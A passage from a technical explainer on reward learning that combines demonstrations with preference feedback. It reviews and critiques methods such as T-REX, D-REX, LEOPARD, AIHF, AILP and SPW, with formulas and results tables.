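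The method assumes that the demonstrator is better than random and that more noise means worse performance. If so, features that become more common as noise increases are probably bad, and features that are equally common at every level probably don't matter.

Brown, Goo and Niekum also derive a condition under which an agent is certain to beat its demonstrator. With a linear reward whose weights have absolute values adding up to at most 1, it is enough that

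$$J(\pi^*) - J(D) > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

The left side is the demonstrator's shortfall, which is the true reward of the best policy minus that of the demonstrations. A bad demonstrator is easier to beat than a good one because this shortfall is larger. On the right, ε_Φ is the largest difference between the learned policy and the best policy in any expected feature total, and ‖ε‖∞ is the largest error in the learned reward at any state. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 adds 2 to the right side. The condition does not show that noise produces a reward accurate enough to satisfy it.

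In tests on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, D-REX beat the best demonstration on every task except Pong, again counting the best of three runs. However, the demonstrations came from half-trained agents, so they were not hard to beat. As a check, the researchers trained other agents without demonstrations, using a reward of 1 for every step they stayed alive. These agents also beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert. They scored almost nothing in Enduro and Seaquest, where an agent can survive by doing nothing, so D-REX's results in those two games are better evidence that it had learned something about the task.

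For Atari, the ranking was not entirely automatic, because the researchers also added a few recordings of an agent doing nothing and ranked them last. Without these recordings, some agents stayed at the start screen and collected a small reward for doing so.

Noise levels also contain information that D-REX does not use. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) proves that when the ranking loss is fitted to three trajectories, the middle one gets a reward halfway between the other two. Noise levels of 0%, 1% and 100% therefore lead to the same rewards as 0%, 50% and 100%, although 1% noise may do hardly any harm. The paper's method estimates an S-shaped curve of performance against noise, then fits the reward to that curve. On HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, its agents improved on the demonstrations by 163%, 192% and 141%,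 compared with 49%, 89% and 39% for D-REX. A table-tennis robot trained this way returned the ball 32% faster than in the user's demonstration, with 40% more topspin. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) raises the more basic concern that performance may not fall steadily with noise in complex tasks.

Comparing demonstrations with purely random behaviour is even simpler, but it gives only weak information about the reward. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) tested this in gridworlds in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. They gave one learner optimal demonstrations labelled as better than random runs, and gave the same demonstrations to Bayesian IRL. The two did almost equally well with up to five demonstrations, but Bayesian IRL did much better with more. Many wrong rewards also rank an expert above a random walk, and converting demonstrations into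 preferences discards the action-by-action detail that Bayesian IRL uses.

### Comparing demonstrations with the agent

Comparing the demonstrator with the agent itself is more demanding, because the agent improves during training. In adversarial imitation learning, which predates T-REX, a reward model learns to score the demonstrator above the agent while the agent tries to raise its own score. *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (Sikchi, Saran and colleagues, 2022) describes such methods as a game with a single ranking, demonstrator above agent. If the game instead uses only a fixed set of ranked trajectories, it becomes T-REX. The paper's own algorithm can use both kinds of ranking.

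LEOPARD, by Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), applies this idea to preferences and to both good and failed demonstrations. (Its first author, Jason Brown, is not the Daniel Brown of T-REX and D-REX.) The method appears in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*. It represents all feedback as partial orderings, which are rankings that may leave some pairs uncompared. Each trajectory in an ordering counts as a choice from a set containing itself and everything ranked below it:

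$$P(\xi_i) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(\xi_i))}{\exp(\beta R(\xi_i)) + \sum_{\xi_k < \xi_i} \exp(\beta R(\xi_k))}$$

Here ξₖ < ξᵢ means that the feedback ranks ξₖ below ξᵢ. The likelihood of all the feedback is the product of these factors over every trajectory in every ordering, and β can differ between sources. For two trajectories, this is the Bradley-Terry model. For a complete ranking, it is the product of choices that Palan and colleagues used when people ranked three trajectories.

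Each preference is a separate ordering. The demonstrations share one large ordering, which places good demonstrations above every trajectory the agent has produced and places those trajectories above the failed demonstrations. If the person has also ranked the demonstrations within either group, the ordering includes that ranking. Training proceeds in rounds, as in RLHF, and the agent's new trajectories are added to the large ordering after each round.

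As a small example, take a good demonstration D, two agent trajectories A₁ and A₂, and a failed demonstration F. The person has also said that A₁ is better than A₂. Suppose that β = 1 and the current reward function gives D, A₁, A₂ and F rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The factor for D is

$$P(D) = \frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^1 + e^0 + e^{-1}} \approx 0.64$$

| Choice | Factor | Factor if all rewards double |
|---|---|---|
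| D over A₁, A₂ and F | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| A₁ over F | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| A₂ over F | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| A₁ over A₂ (the preference) | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Product | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Loss (minus the log of the product) | 1.19 | 0.42 |

No trajectory ranks below F, so F has no factor of its own. It appears only in the denominators of the other trajectories' factors, and fitting the reward lowers its value. According to Brown, Ek and Mullins, the framework of Jeon and colleagues cannot represent a failed demonstration because it only models what a person picked.

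### What does a loss below log 2 guarantee?

If the loss is below log 2 (about 0.69), the learned reward agrees with every ordering in the feedback. To see why, suppose that it gets one pair wrong, and gives ξₐ at least as much reward as ξ_b although the feedback ranks ξ_b higher. The denominator for ξ_b then contains its own term and another at least as large. Its factor is therefore at most one half, which adds at least log 2 to the loss. The other factors can't compensate, because each is a probability and adds at least zero. (LEOPARD also adds a penalty for rewards that change abruptly from step to step, which is never negative either.)

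In the table, the original and doubled rewards both put every pair in the right order, but only the doubled ones pass this test. A loss above log 2 therefore doesn't show that the rewards put any pair in the wrong order.

Some reasonable losses lack this property. Brown, Ek and Mullins consider an alternative that depends only on the probability that the person would pick any one of the demonstrations over the agent's trajectories. Suppose two demonstrations have rewards of 5 and −5 and the agent's trajectory has a reward of 0. The alternative loss is only 0.007 because the first demonstration scores so well, even though the second ranks below the agent's trajectory. If the agent has to learn the second behaviour before it can reach the first, it may never reach the first. In LEOPARD, the second demonstration alone would add 5 to the loss.

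The guarantee is hard to reach in practice because it requires the loss, summed over all the feedback, to be below log 2 (about 0.69). With 500 preferences, the loss is about 5 even if the reward model predicts each one with 99% probability. If a person gives two contradictory answers about the same pair, the loss can never fall below log 2. LEOPARD stops training when the loss has roughly levelled off, whether or not it has reached this threshold.

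### How does this differ from maximum-entropy IRL?

The two likelihoods differ in their denominators. In maximum-entropy IRL, the denominator sums over every trajectory the person could have produced. In LEOPARD, it sums over only the demonstration, any lower-ranked demonstrations and the trajectories the agent has produced. A program can compute LEOPARD's sum exactly without knowing the environment's dynamics.

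Two IRL methods approximate the full sum with random or perturbed trajectories, and Brown, Goo and Niekum describe both as special cases of D-REX with a single noise level. But a method that samples trajectories to estimate the full sum has to correct for how likely each one was to be sampled. LEOPARD makes no such correction because its denominator is a list of trajectories that the demonstration should be preferred to, not an estimate of the full sum.

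LEOPARD therefore learns nothing directly from a demonstration about behaviour that neither the demonstrator nor the agent has produced, whereas maximum-entropy IRL treats such behaviour as rejected. If LEOPARD's reward model overrates a new behaviour and the agent tries it, that behaviour joins the pool and the next fit lowers its reward.

Including the demonstration in its own denominator also keeps the loss above zero. The researchers' comparison method, a deep version of maximum-entropy IRL, has a loss with no lower bound. They therefore could not train its reward model until the loss settled and had to set the number of passes over the data in advance.

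### LEOPARD on four tasks

Brown, Ek and Mullins tested LEOPARD on four simulated tasks from the Gymnasium suite, with 16 random seeds per condition. Half Cheetah and Ant are running robots, Lunar Lander is the landing task from earlier experiments, and Cliff Walking is a small grid where the agent must reach a goal without falling off an edge. All the feedback was synthetic. A simulated person answered comparisons according to the Bradley-Terry model, which LEOPARD also assumes. Good demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward. Failed ones came from agents trained on its negative, so they showed agents trained to do badly rather than unsuccessful attempts at the task.

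One baseline learned a reward from demonstrations with deep IRL and then fine-tuned it on preferences. The other was AILP, which adds a preference loss to adversarial imitation. The table shows the average final true reward, using each baseline's best training setting for each task.

| Feedback | Method | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half demonstrations, half preferences | LEOPARD | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
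| | IRL, then preferences | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |
| | AILP | 25 | −172 | −684 | 150 |
| Demonstrations only | LEOPARD | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| | IRL | 1,790 | 849 | −159 | 1,780 |
| | AILP | −45 | 554 | −100 | 555 |

Given both demonstrations and preferences, LEOPARD beat the baselines by a wide margin on every task. The margin was wide partly because the two-stage baseline was weak. It did worse than IRL with demonstrations alone on all four tasks, and worse than LEOPARD with preferences alone, which is close to ordinary RLHF, on every task but Cliff Walking. LEOPARD also received the ranking of the demonstrations, which neither baseline can use.

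With demonstrations only, IRL had the higher average on Cliff Walking, but the standard errors (199 for LEOPARD and 102 for IRL) are too large to separate the two methods. The Cliff Walking averages leave out runs with very low rewards, in which the agent kept walking off the cliff. This raised LEOPARD's average, because it removed three of LEOPARD's 16 demonstration-only runs and none of IRL's.

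The researchers also varied the type of feedback given to LEOPARD while keeping the total amount the same. For example, a mixture of two types contained half as much of each as a run with that type alone. The table shows final rewards with standard errors.

| Feedback given to LEOPARD | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 4,960 ± 574 | −252 ± 2 | −163 ± 20 | 1,510 ± 491 |
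| Good demonstrations | 5,020 ± 555 | 580 ± 199 | **−34 ± 26** | **3,000 ± 390** |
| Preferences and good demonstrations | **5,650 ± 386** | 670 ± 116 | −140 ± 50 | 2,630 ± 322 |
| Good and failed demonstrations | 2,870 ± 609 | **883 ± 79** | −169 ± 107 | 754 ± 339 |
| All three | 3,640 ± 603 | 514 ± 133 | −120 ± 11 | 1,580 ± 296 |

Good demonstrations alone were best on Lunar Lander and Ant, and adding preferences was best on Half Cheetah. According to the paper's text, the mixture of all three types was best on Cliff Walking, but good and failed demonstrations rank first in its table of final scores, with 883 compared to 514 for the mixture.

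Most of the differences between using good demonstrations alone and combining them with preferences are within the noise. On Half Cheetah, the combination scored 630 higher, but the standard error of that difference is about 680. So at a fixed budget, these tests don't show that replacing half the good demonstrations with preferences helps, though it seldom hurts much. Replacing half of them with failed demonstrations clearly hurt performance on Half Cheetah and Ant.

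Learning from preferences alone failed on Cliff Walking, where the agents scored −252. An episode lasts 250 steps and each step spent away from the goal subtracts 1 from the score, so the agents practically never reached the goal. A demonstration shows the learner where the goal is.

### What if the agent overtakes its demonstrator?

The main objection to ranking demonstrations above the agent's trajectories is that the label becomes false once the agent does better. Suppose a demonstration is worth 10 and the agent finds a trajectory worth 12. LEOPARD still labels the demonstration as better, and the next fit lowers the reward for the behavior that made the agent's trajectory better. A loss below log 2 would then guarantee that the learned reward ranks this pair incorrectly.

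Preferences can counteract this, since a person will favour clips of the better behaviour. But in LEOPARD the person compares agent clips only with other agent clips, so they cannot indicate that the agent has surpassed the demonstrator. A lower β for the demonstration ordering would weaken the true labels as well as the false ones.

Brown, Ek and Mullins explicitly rank good demonstrations above the agent's future behaviour, and their list of limitations doesn't mention that the agent could become better than the demonstrations. Their experiments were unlikely to expose this problem, because the demonstrators were the best of several agents trained on the true reward. They met the reverse problem on Cliff Walking, where an untrained agent can easily be as bad as a failed demonstration. There they stopped ranking the agent above the failed demonstrations, and ranked both only below the good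 ones. They made no similar exception for an agent that outperforms the good demonstrations.

A guarantee from Sikchi and colleagues shows the same limit. It bounds the absolute difference between the agent's true reward and the expert's, so as the training errors shrink, the agent can be neither much worse than the expert nor much better. This is fine when the expert is optimal, but it prevents the agent from improving much on a suboptimal expert.

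T-REX and D-REX avoid the problem because they only compare trajectories that exist before the agent starts training. A three-metre walk is still better than a two-metre one, however good the agent becomes. Similarly, the automatic Atari labels were fairly safe because they compared demonstrations only with clips from the agent's first attempts.

The drawback is that T-REX and D-REX never update the reward after learning it. As *Imitating the Imperfect* points out, an agent that outperforms its demonstrator reaches states that no demonstration covers. The reward model has to extrapolate in those states, and if it does so wrongly, as it probably did in Hero, neither method corrects the error.

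Asking the person to compare the agent's behavior with the demonstrations would provide evidence of which they prefer, so their preference wouldn't have to be assumed. Brown, Coleman and colleagues tested this in Breakout with a Bayesian version of T-REX. The best demonstration scored 32 points. A policy trained on the most probable reward scored 401, but its predicted value was very uncertain, with an average of 98 and a 5th percentile of −370. The method also overrated a policy that scored zero because it never released the ball, giving it an average predicted value of 41.

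The researchers then added one episode from each policy, ranking the good policy's episode above all 12 demonstrations and the idle policy's below them. The good policy's predicted value rose to 607, with a 5th percentile of 289, and the idle policy's fell to −5.

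## Is it better to train on both at once or one after the other?

A DemPref robot loses nothing by processing demonstrations before preferences, because it carries its whole belief about the reward from one stage to the next. Deep learning methods usually carry over much less. The standard sequence has three stages:

1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrations (behavioural cloning).
2. Fit a reward model to the preferences.
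3. Train the cloned policy further by reinforcement learning, to maximise the learned reward.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, argue that this sequence wastes data because it trains the reward model without the demonstrations. If the preferences are scarce, or compare only mediocre behaviour, the third stage optimises an inaccurate reward even though good demonstrations were available.

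The third stage can also undo what the policy learned in the first. If the demonstrations only supply a starting policy, their influence can fade as training continues, because the best policy for a given reward doesn't depend on where training began. For example, in the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye fell when the researchers phased out the imitation loss.

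A common safeguard is to penalise the policy π for moving away from the cloned policy. The third stage then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\pi}[R(\xi)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{clone}})$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. If the policy chooses among whole trajectories, the solution is

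$$\pi(\xi) \propto \pi_{\text{clone}}(\xi)\,\exp(\beta R(\xi))$$

With the penalty, the demonstrations keep their influence as a multiplier on each trajectory's probability. But the penalty also preserves gaps in the demonstrations, because a trajectory that the clone never produces keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward.

When training is sequential, the first stage can give the second more than a starting policy. BRIDGE, for instance, uses demonstrations to shortlist policies before collecting preferences, and it has a regret guarantee when the demonstrators are optimal. The information passed between stages may therefore matter more than whether training is sequential or joint.

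### One objective for both signals

Li and colleagues' own method, AIHF (Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback), fits a single reward model, with parameters θ, to both datasets. Its objective has two levels:

$$\max_\theta \; w_1 L_1(\pi_\theta) + L_2(R_\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi L_3(\pi; R_\theta)$$

L₁ is the average log-probability that the policy assigns to the demonstrated actions. L₂ is the average log-probability of the person's answers under the Bradley-Terry model. L₃ is the policy's expected reward, minus a penalty for departing from some initial policy. The coefficient w₁ sets how much the demonstrations count.

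The constraint distinguishes AIHF from cloning, which adjusts the policy directly until it fits the demonstrations. AIHF can raise L₁ only by changing the reward so that the best policy for that reward acts more like the demonstrator.

Finding the best policy after every small change to the reward would take too long, so the algorithm alternates between the two levels:

1. Improve the policy for the current reward with some reinforcement learning.
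2. Sample a demonstration ξᴰ, a trajectory ξᴬ from the agent, and a pair of trajectories in which the person preferred ξ⁺ to ξ⁻.
3. Move θ a small step in the direction

$$w_1\big[\nabla R(\xi^D) - \nabla R(\xi^A)\big] + \big[1 - P(\xi^+ \succ \xi^-)\big]\big[\nabla R(\xi^+) - \nabla R(\xi^-)\big]$$

Here ∇R is the direction of change in θ that raises a trajectory's reward fastest. The first part raises the reward of the demonstration and lowers that of the agent's trajectory. With a linear reward, ∇R is the list of feature totals, so this part is the update that Ziebart and colleagues used, demonstrated totals minus expected ones. The second part raises the reward of the preferred trajectory and lowers that of the rejected one, but its size depends on how unlikely the answer was under the model. An answer with a predicted probability of 50% counts ten times as much as one with 95%. The demonstration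 part has no such factor and fades only when the agent's trajectories come to resemble the demonstrations.

Li and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches a stationary point, where small changes to θ no longer improve the objective. The average squared gradient over K iterations shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. The theorem doesn't show how that point compares with the result of training in the usual sequence.

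Setting w₁ = 0 recovers RLHF. The policy then disappears from the upper level, so the reward depends only on the preferences. One can therefore fit the reward first and optimise the policy afterwards. The demonstrations matter only if they shaped the initial policy.

### Does pooling the data give a better estimate?

Li and colleagues support joint training with an example in which a person chooses between two equally good options, so the correct probability of choosing option 1 is 50%. One case has many demonstrations and few comparisons, and the other has the reverse. In both cases, the small dataset happens to favour option 1 by six to four, while the large one is evenly split. The table shows the estimated probability of choosing option 1, with β = 1.

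| Data | Demonstrations only | Comparisons only | Usual sequence | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 demonstrations, 10 comparisons | 50% | 60% | 60% | 51% |
| 10 demonstrations, 100 comparisons | 60% | 50% | 60% | 51% |

Training on one dataset after the other multiplies the odds from the two, so the noise in the small dataset passes directly into the result. Joint training counts all 110 choices equally and estimates the probability as 56/110. With only two options, a demonstration and a comparison are the same kind of choice, so pooling them makes a larger sample. If p is the true probability, the variance of the joint estimate is p(1 − p)/110, which is lower than the variance from either dataset alone.

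However, a bad estimate does no harm in this example. The two options have equal reward, so a policy that picks option 1 60% of the time has no regret. When the options differ, multiplying the odds can help. Suppose a person picks the better option 75% of the time, both when demonstrating and when comparing, and the data are unlimited. Joint training produces a policy that also picks it 75% of the time. Sequential training multiplies odds of 3 to 1 by odds of 3 to 1, so its policy picks the better option 90% of the time and earns more reward. The argument therefore shows that joint training estimates the person's choice probabilities better, but not that it always produces a better policy.

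In a larger example with 50 options, the 2,000 demonstrations leave out the last five, but the learner also receives 200 comparisons of each possible pair. The cloned policy gives the missing options a probability of zero, so sequential training does too, even though the comparisons include them. Joint training avoids this. The rewards differ by less than 0.01, so leaving out five options barely lowers the expected reward here, but it would lower it a lot if one of them were much better than the rest.

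Pooling also assumes that the person follows the same reward, with the same reliability, in both kinds of feedback. Suppose option 1 is better by one unit of reward and, as in most of Bıyık and colleagues' experiments, β is 0.02 for demonstrations and 1 for comparisons. On average, option 1 would then appear in 50.5 of 100 demonstrations and win 7.3 of 10 comparisons. The pooled share is about 53%, so a learner that uses β = 1 for both would infer a reward difference of 0.1 instead of 1. Lowering w₁ would reduce this error, and giving each signal its own β would remove it, if the designer knew the right values.

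### Joint training on simulated robots

Li and colleagues tested AIHF on three simulated robots that have to move forward, with 10,000 demonstrations and 20,000 preferences. They built the datasets from an agent's behaviour at successive points in its training, and used only its low- and medium-quality behaviour for the preferences. The table shows the average true score of each kind of data.

| Robot | Rejected in comparisons | Preferred in comparisons | Demonstrations |
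|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,345 | 3,025 | 3,560 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,226 | 9,434 | 11,635 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 | 5,092 | 5,453 |

AIHF started from a random policy. RLHF started from a clone of the demonstrator, as did IPL (Inverse Preference Learning), which learns a policy from preferences without a separate reward model. AIHF still ended up ahead of both on all three robots, and RLHF did not improve on its clone. Li and colleagues plot learning curves averaged over three runs but give no final scores, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

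The design made the first suspected fault as damaging as possible. RLHF's reward model had not been trained on any behaviour as good as the clone's, so it had to extrapolate as soon as reinforcement learning began, whereas AIHF's reward model had been trained on the demonstrations. Testing whether training on both at once matters would also require a sequential learner whose reward model receives the demonstrations, for example through automatic labels like those in the Atari experiments, but Li and colleagues did not include one. LEOPARD's win over a sequential baseline leaves a similar doubt, because that baseline did worse with both signals than with demonstrations alone.

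### A discriminator that also fits preferences

*Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences* (Taranovic, Kupcsik and colleagues, 2023) combines the two signals differently. In adversarial imitation learning, the reward model is a discriminator trained to distinguish the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the agent's. The paper's method, AILP, adds a second loss that trains the same function to fit a person's preferences.

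Simply adding a preference loss to the discriminator works badly, according to Taranovic and colleagues, because the discriminator's output is not a fixed reward. It depends on what the agent currently does. Suppose that in some state the demonstrator takes action A 80% of the time and action B 20%, while the agent starts with the opposite habit and gradually learns to match. If the discriminator sees equal amounts of data from both, a perfect one would give these probabilities that an action came from the demonstrator:

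| Action | Early in training | Once the agent matches | Log-probability under the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | −0.22 |
| B | 20% | 50% | −1.61 |

Once the agent matches the demonstrator, the discriminator can no longer rank one action above another, whereas a preference between two trajectories stays the same throughout training.

The demonstrator's probabilities in the last column don't change either, and AILP uses them to connect the two losses. A discriminator implicitly estimates the ratio between the agent's and the demonstrator's probabilities for an action. The agent's probability is known, so the algorithm can calculate the demonstrator's. AILP treats the logarithm of that probability as the reward, sums it along each trajectory, and applies the preference loss to the totals.

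The preference loss is a hinge loss, which is zero whenever the preferred trajectory already has the higher total. Taranovic and colleagues found it more stable than the Bradley-Terry loss, which keeps pushing the two totals apart. When the preferred trajectory's total is higher by 1, the Bradley-Terry loss is still 0.31.

The agent first explores without any reward, as in PEBBLE. It then repeatedly collects new behaviour, asks about the pairs whose answers it is least able to predict, updates the discriminator with both losses, and trains its policy using the updated discriminator. A designer can multiply the preference loss by a constant to make preferences count for more or less.

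In the last step, when training the policy, Taranovic and colleagues leave out the term for the agent's own probability because it tended to overwhelm the other terms. The policy therefore maximises a different function from the one the preferences constrain. They argue that the missing term only discourages large changes to the policy, so dropping it should affect the speed of learning but not the final result.

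Taranovic and colleagues report that AILP outperformed several baselines on standard benchmarks and efficiently learned difficult robot manipulation tasks. But when Brown, Ek and Mullins tested AILP with both demonstrations and preferences, it scored far below LEOPARD on all four of their tasks.

### Do the two losses pull against each other?

AILP assumes that the trajectory a person prefers is also the one the demonstrator would be more likely to produce. If the person prefers a behaviour that the demonstrator rarely shows, the preference loss raises its score while the discriminator loss lowers it. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that this interference between AILP's losses destabilises training. This is plausible, but the paper's experiments don't include AILP, so they don't test it directly.

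Their alternative, Search-Based Preference Weighting (SPW), has only a preference loss. It uses the demonstrations to help with credit assignment, working out which steps made a trajectory better or worse. An answer to a preference query constrains only the difference between the two clips' total rewards. If a robot arm grasps an object in one clip and misses it in the other, a reward for the grasp would fit the answer, but so would a slightly higher reward at every step of the better clip. In a box-closing task, Gao and colleagues found that an ordinary reward model had learned almost the same reward for every step.

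(They explain this by saying that the Bradley-Terry loss stops pushing once the preferred clip is ahead. Taranovic and colleagues describe the same loss as pushing too far, and the formula supports them. A simpler explanation is that the answers say nothing about how to divide the total.)

SPW works in three steps. For each step t of a labelled clip, it searches the demonstrations for the most similar state-action pair and measures the distance dₜ to it. It then turns the distances into weights that add up to 1 within the clip:

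$$v_t = \frac{\exp(-d_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(-d_{t'}/\tau)}$$

Finally, it fits the Bradley-Terry model to the weighted sum of rewards, Σ vₜ r(sₜ, aₜ), instead of the plain sum. The temperature τ controls how uneven the weights are. With τ = 0.7, the best value in Gao and colleagues' tests, three steps at distances of 0, 0.7 and 1.4 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. As τ grows, the weights become equal and the method turns into ordinary preference learning.

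The weights apply to rejected clips too, so SPW can penalize the wrong part of a clip. Suppose a robot carries a cup just as the demonstrator did and then drops it. The drop resembles nothing in the demonstrations, so it gets a small weight, and training mostly lowers the reward for the good carrying. This does little harm if preferred clips contain the same carrying and raise its reward again, but SPW is poorly suited to learning about mistakes that no demonstrator makes.

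Gao and colleagues tested SPW on eight simulated manipulation tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, using one demonstration and either 100 or 200 preferences. All methods learned only from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. The table shows success rates averaged over the eight tasks, with five runs per task.

| Method | 100 preferences | 200 preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 45.2% | 42.5% |
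| Clone the demonstration, then learn from preferences | 41.5% | 41.5% |
| Fit the reward to the demonstration, then to preferences | 30.0% | 31.0% |
| Add artificial preferences for the demonstration | 47.2% | 44.9% |
| SPW | 62.1% | 68.7% |

SPW's biggest gains came in tasks where preferences alone mostly failed. With 100 preferences, it closed a box in 47% of attempts, compared with 2% for ordinary preference learning. With 200, it succeeded in 75% of attempts at a sweeping task, compared with 23% for preferences alone. The demonstration alone wasn't enough either. Cloning it opened a drawer in 72% of attempts but succeeded in 7% to 30% of attempts on six other tasks.

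SPW also worked on the two tasks where Gao and colleagues tested it with 200 answers from real people. It succeeded 56% of the time at closing the box and 70% of the time at sweeping an object into a hole. The method with artificial preferences succeeded 2% and 40% of the time, respectively.

Both sequential methods did worse than using no demonstration. Gao and colleagues conclude that pretraining on a demonstration makes the network overfit to it. But the test also removed the main benefit of cloning in Atari, which was to lead agents to situations worth comparing. Here the agent learned from a fixed recording and could not explore, so a better starting policy didn't give it better clips.

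The evidence that the signals conflict is weaker than the evidence for SPW. Gao and colleagues note that the method with artificial preferences tended to do worse with 200 real preferences than with 100, and suggest that the real and artificial preferences contradicted each other. But learning from preferences alone declined slightly more, even though there were no demonstrations for the preferences to contradict.

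A more informative comparison is between SPW and a variant that used the same weights but applied them through an extra loss, which pulled each step's reward towards its weighted share of the total. With 200 preferences, the variant succeeded 37% of the time in the sweeping task, compared with 75% for SPW, and it also did worse in the other two tasks tested. An added loss can therefore hurt performance even when it uses the same information, although this one was quite different from AILP's discriminator loss.

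### The same sequence in language models

Developers of language models use the same sequence. The state is the text so far, an action adds the next token (a word or part of one), and a trajectory is a complete response to a user's prompt. The cloning stage, called supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to copy written example responses. RLHF follows, usually with a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned version.

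Li and colleagues ran their clearest test of training with scarce preference data on a model with one billion parameters. The 10,000 demonstrations were responses that people had preferred in an existing dataset of comparisons. A separate reward model scored the results, and the table shows averages over three runs.

| Method | 5,000 preferences | 10,000 preferences |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.46 | 0.47 |
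| RLHF | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Direct AIHF | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| AIHF | 1.17 | 1.19 |

Halving the number of preferences lowered RLHF's score by 0.19 and AIHF's by 0.02, as expected from the pooling argument. DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) fits the language model to the preferences without a separate reward model. Direct AIHF adds the demonstrations to DPO's loss, so it also trains on both signals at once. With 10,000 preferences it scored below RLHF, so simultaneous training was not enough by itself to beat RLHF. Unlike Direct AIHF, full AIHF has an explicit reward model and keeps correcting it on the language model's new responses.

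Another experiment supports the claim that the usual sequence produces an inaccurate reward. Li and colleagues trained models to write positive film reviews, using 1,000 demonstrations and 1,000 preferences, and then scored each final model's reviews with its own learned reward. The distribution of these scores closely matched that of the true sentiment scores for AIHF but not for RLHF.

The gains were smaller on a model with seven billion parameters, trained on 208,000 demonstrations and 61,100 preferences. AIHF averaged 64.8% over six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, compared with 63.2% for DPO and 59.5% for the fine-tuned model that both started from.

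Demonstrations can also train a reward model without any human preferences. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a mathematical introduction by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (October 2026), describes how to do this. The language model responds to the same prompt as the demonstrator, the reward model learns to score the demonstration higher than that response, and reinforcement learning then improves the language model. These steps repeat with new responses.

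The starting model had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. Its score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions scored out of 10, rose from 5.37 to 6.33 after one round and 6.60 after two. Supervised fine-tuning had evidently not used all the information in the demonstrations. SPIN, which trains the language model on similar pairs without a separate reward model, reached 6.16 after one round but fell to 3.29 after the second.

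Zeng and colleagues then derive joint learning by adding the Bradley-Terry loss for human preferences to this procedure, which gives AIHF. The exact update for demonstrations maximises the difference between the demonstration's reward and that of the model's response, but this difference can grow without limit. As a practical compromise, they pass it through the same logistic function that the Bradley-Terry model uses. Both kinds of data then enter a single preference loss, in which every demonstration is labelled as better than the model's current response. As with LEOPARD, these labels become false if the model's responses become better than the demonstrations.

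On RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, joint training raised average accuracy from 71.2% to 72.6%. Nearly all of the gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.8%. Accuracy fell slightly in both chat categories. Zeng and colleagues report the same figures as the 2024 AIHF paper, and five of the nine researchers worked on both, so their paper does not independently confirm the result.

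## What happens when the two signals are noisy or disagree?

Combining demonstrations and preferences requires deciding how much to trust each. Bayesian methods set this with the rationality coefficient β, while deep learning methods usually multiply each signal's loss by a weight, such as w₁ in AIHF. These have different effects. Halving the weight on demonstrations makes each one count half as much, but it doesn't change how error-prone the demonstrator is assumed to be. Lowering β does change that assumption, to a demonstrator who makes larger and more frequent mistakes.

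### One clumsy demonstration

In the three-trajectory example, suppose the person cares only about clearance, so the true weights are w3 and the best trajectory is C. The robot is hard to steer, so the person ends up demonstrating B. When the robot asks the person to choose between A and C, they correctly choose C. The table shows the robot's belief after both pieces of feedback, with β = 2 for the answer.

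| β for the demonstration | w1, speed only | w2, both equally | w3, clearance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.17 |

With β = 10, someone with weights w3 would demonstrate B 12% of the time, and someone with w2 97% of the time. The demonstration alone raises the probability of w2 to 0.80, and the answer, as before, doesn't change it. Each answer of C over A multiplies the odds of w3 against w2 by 1.76, so the person would have to give that answer four times before w3 became more probable than w2. With β = 2 for the demonstration, one answer is enough.

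The over-trusting robot may not ask the question about A and C, which could correct it. After the demonstration, it expects the answer to yield 0.09 bits of information, compared with 0.27 for the robot that uses β = 2. If a robot stops asking when it expects less than 0.2 bits from a question, as in the earlier stopping example, the over-trusting robot stops before it asks this one.

### Why does too much trust do more harm than too little?

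Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied what happens when the learner's β differs from the person's true β. Simulated people gave demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops in a ten-by-ten gridworld where the reward depended on the colour of each tile. In a calibration step, the researchers gave these people known rewards to pursue and estimated β as the value that made their choices most likely. The learner then inferred an unknown reward from five new pieces of feedback.

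When people were much noisier than a default β of 1 implies, a learner using that default had much higher regret than one using the estimated β. When people were more reliable than the default implies, the two learners did about equally well.

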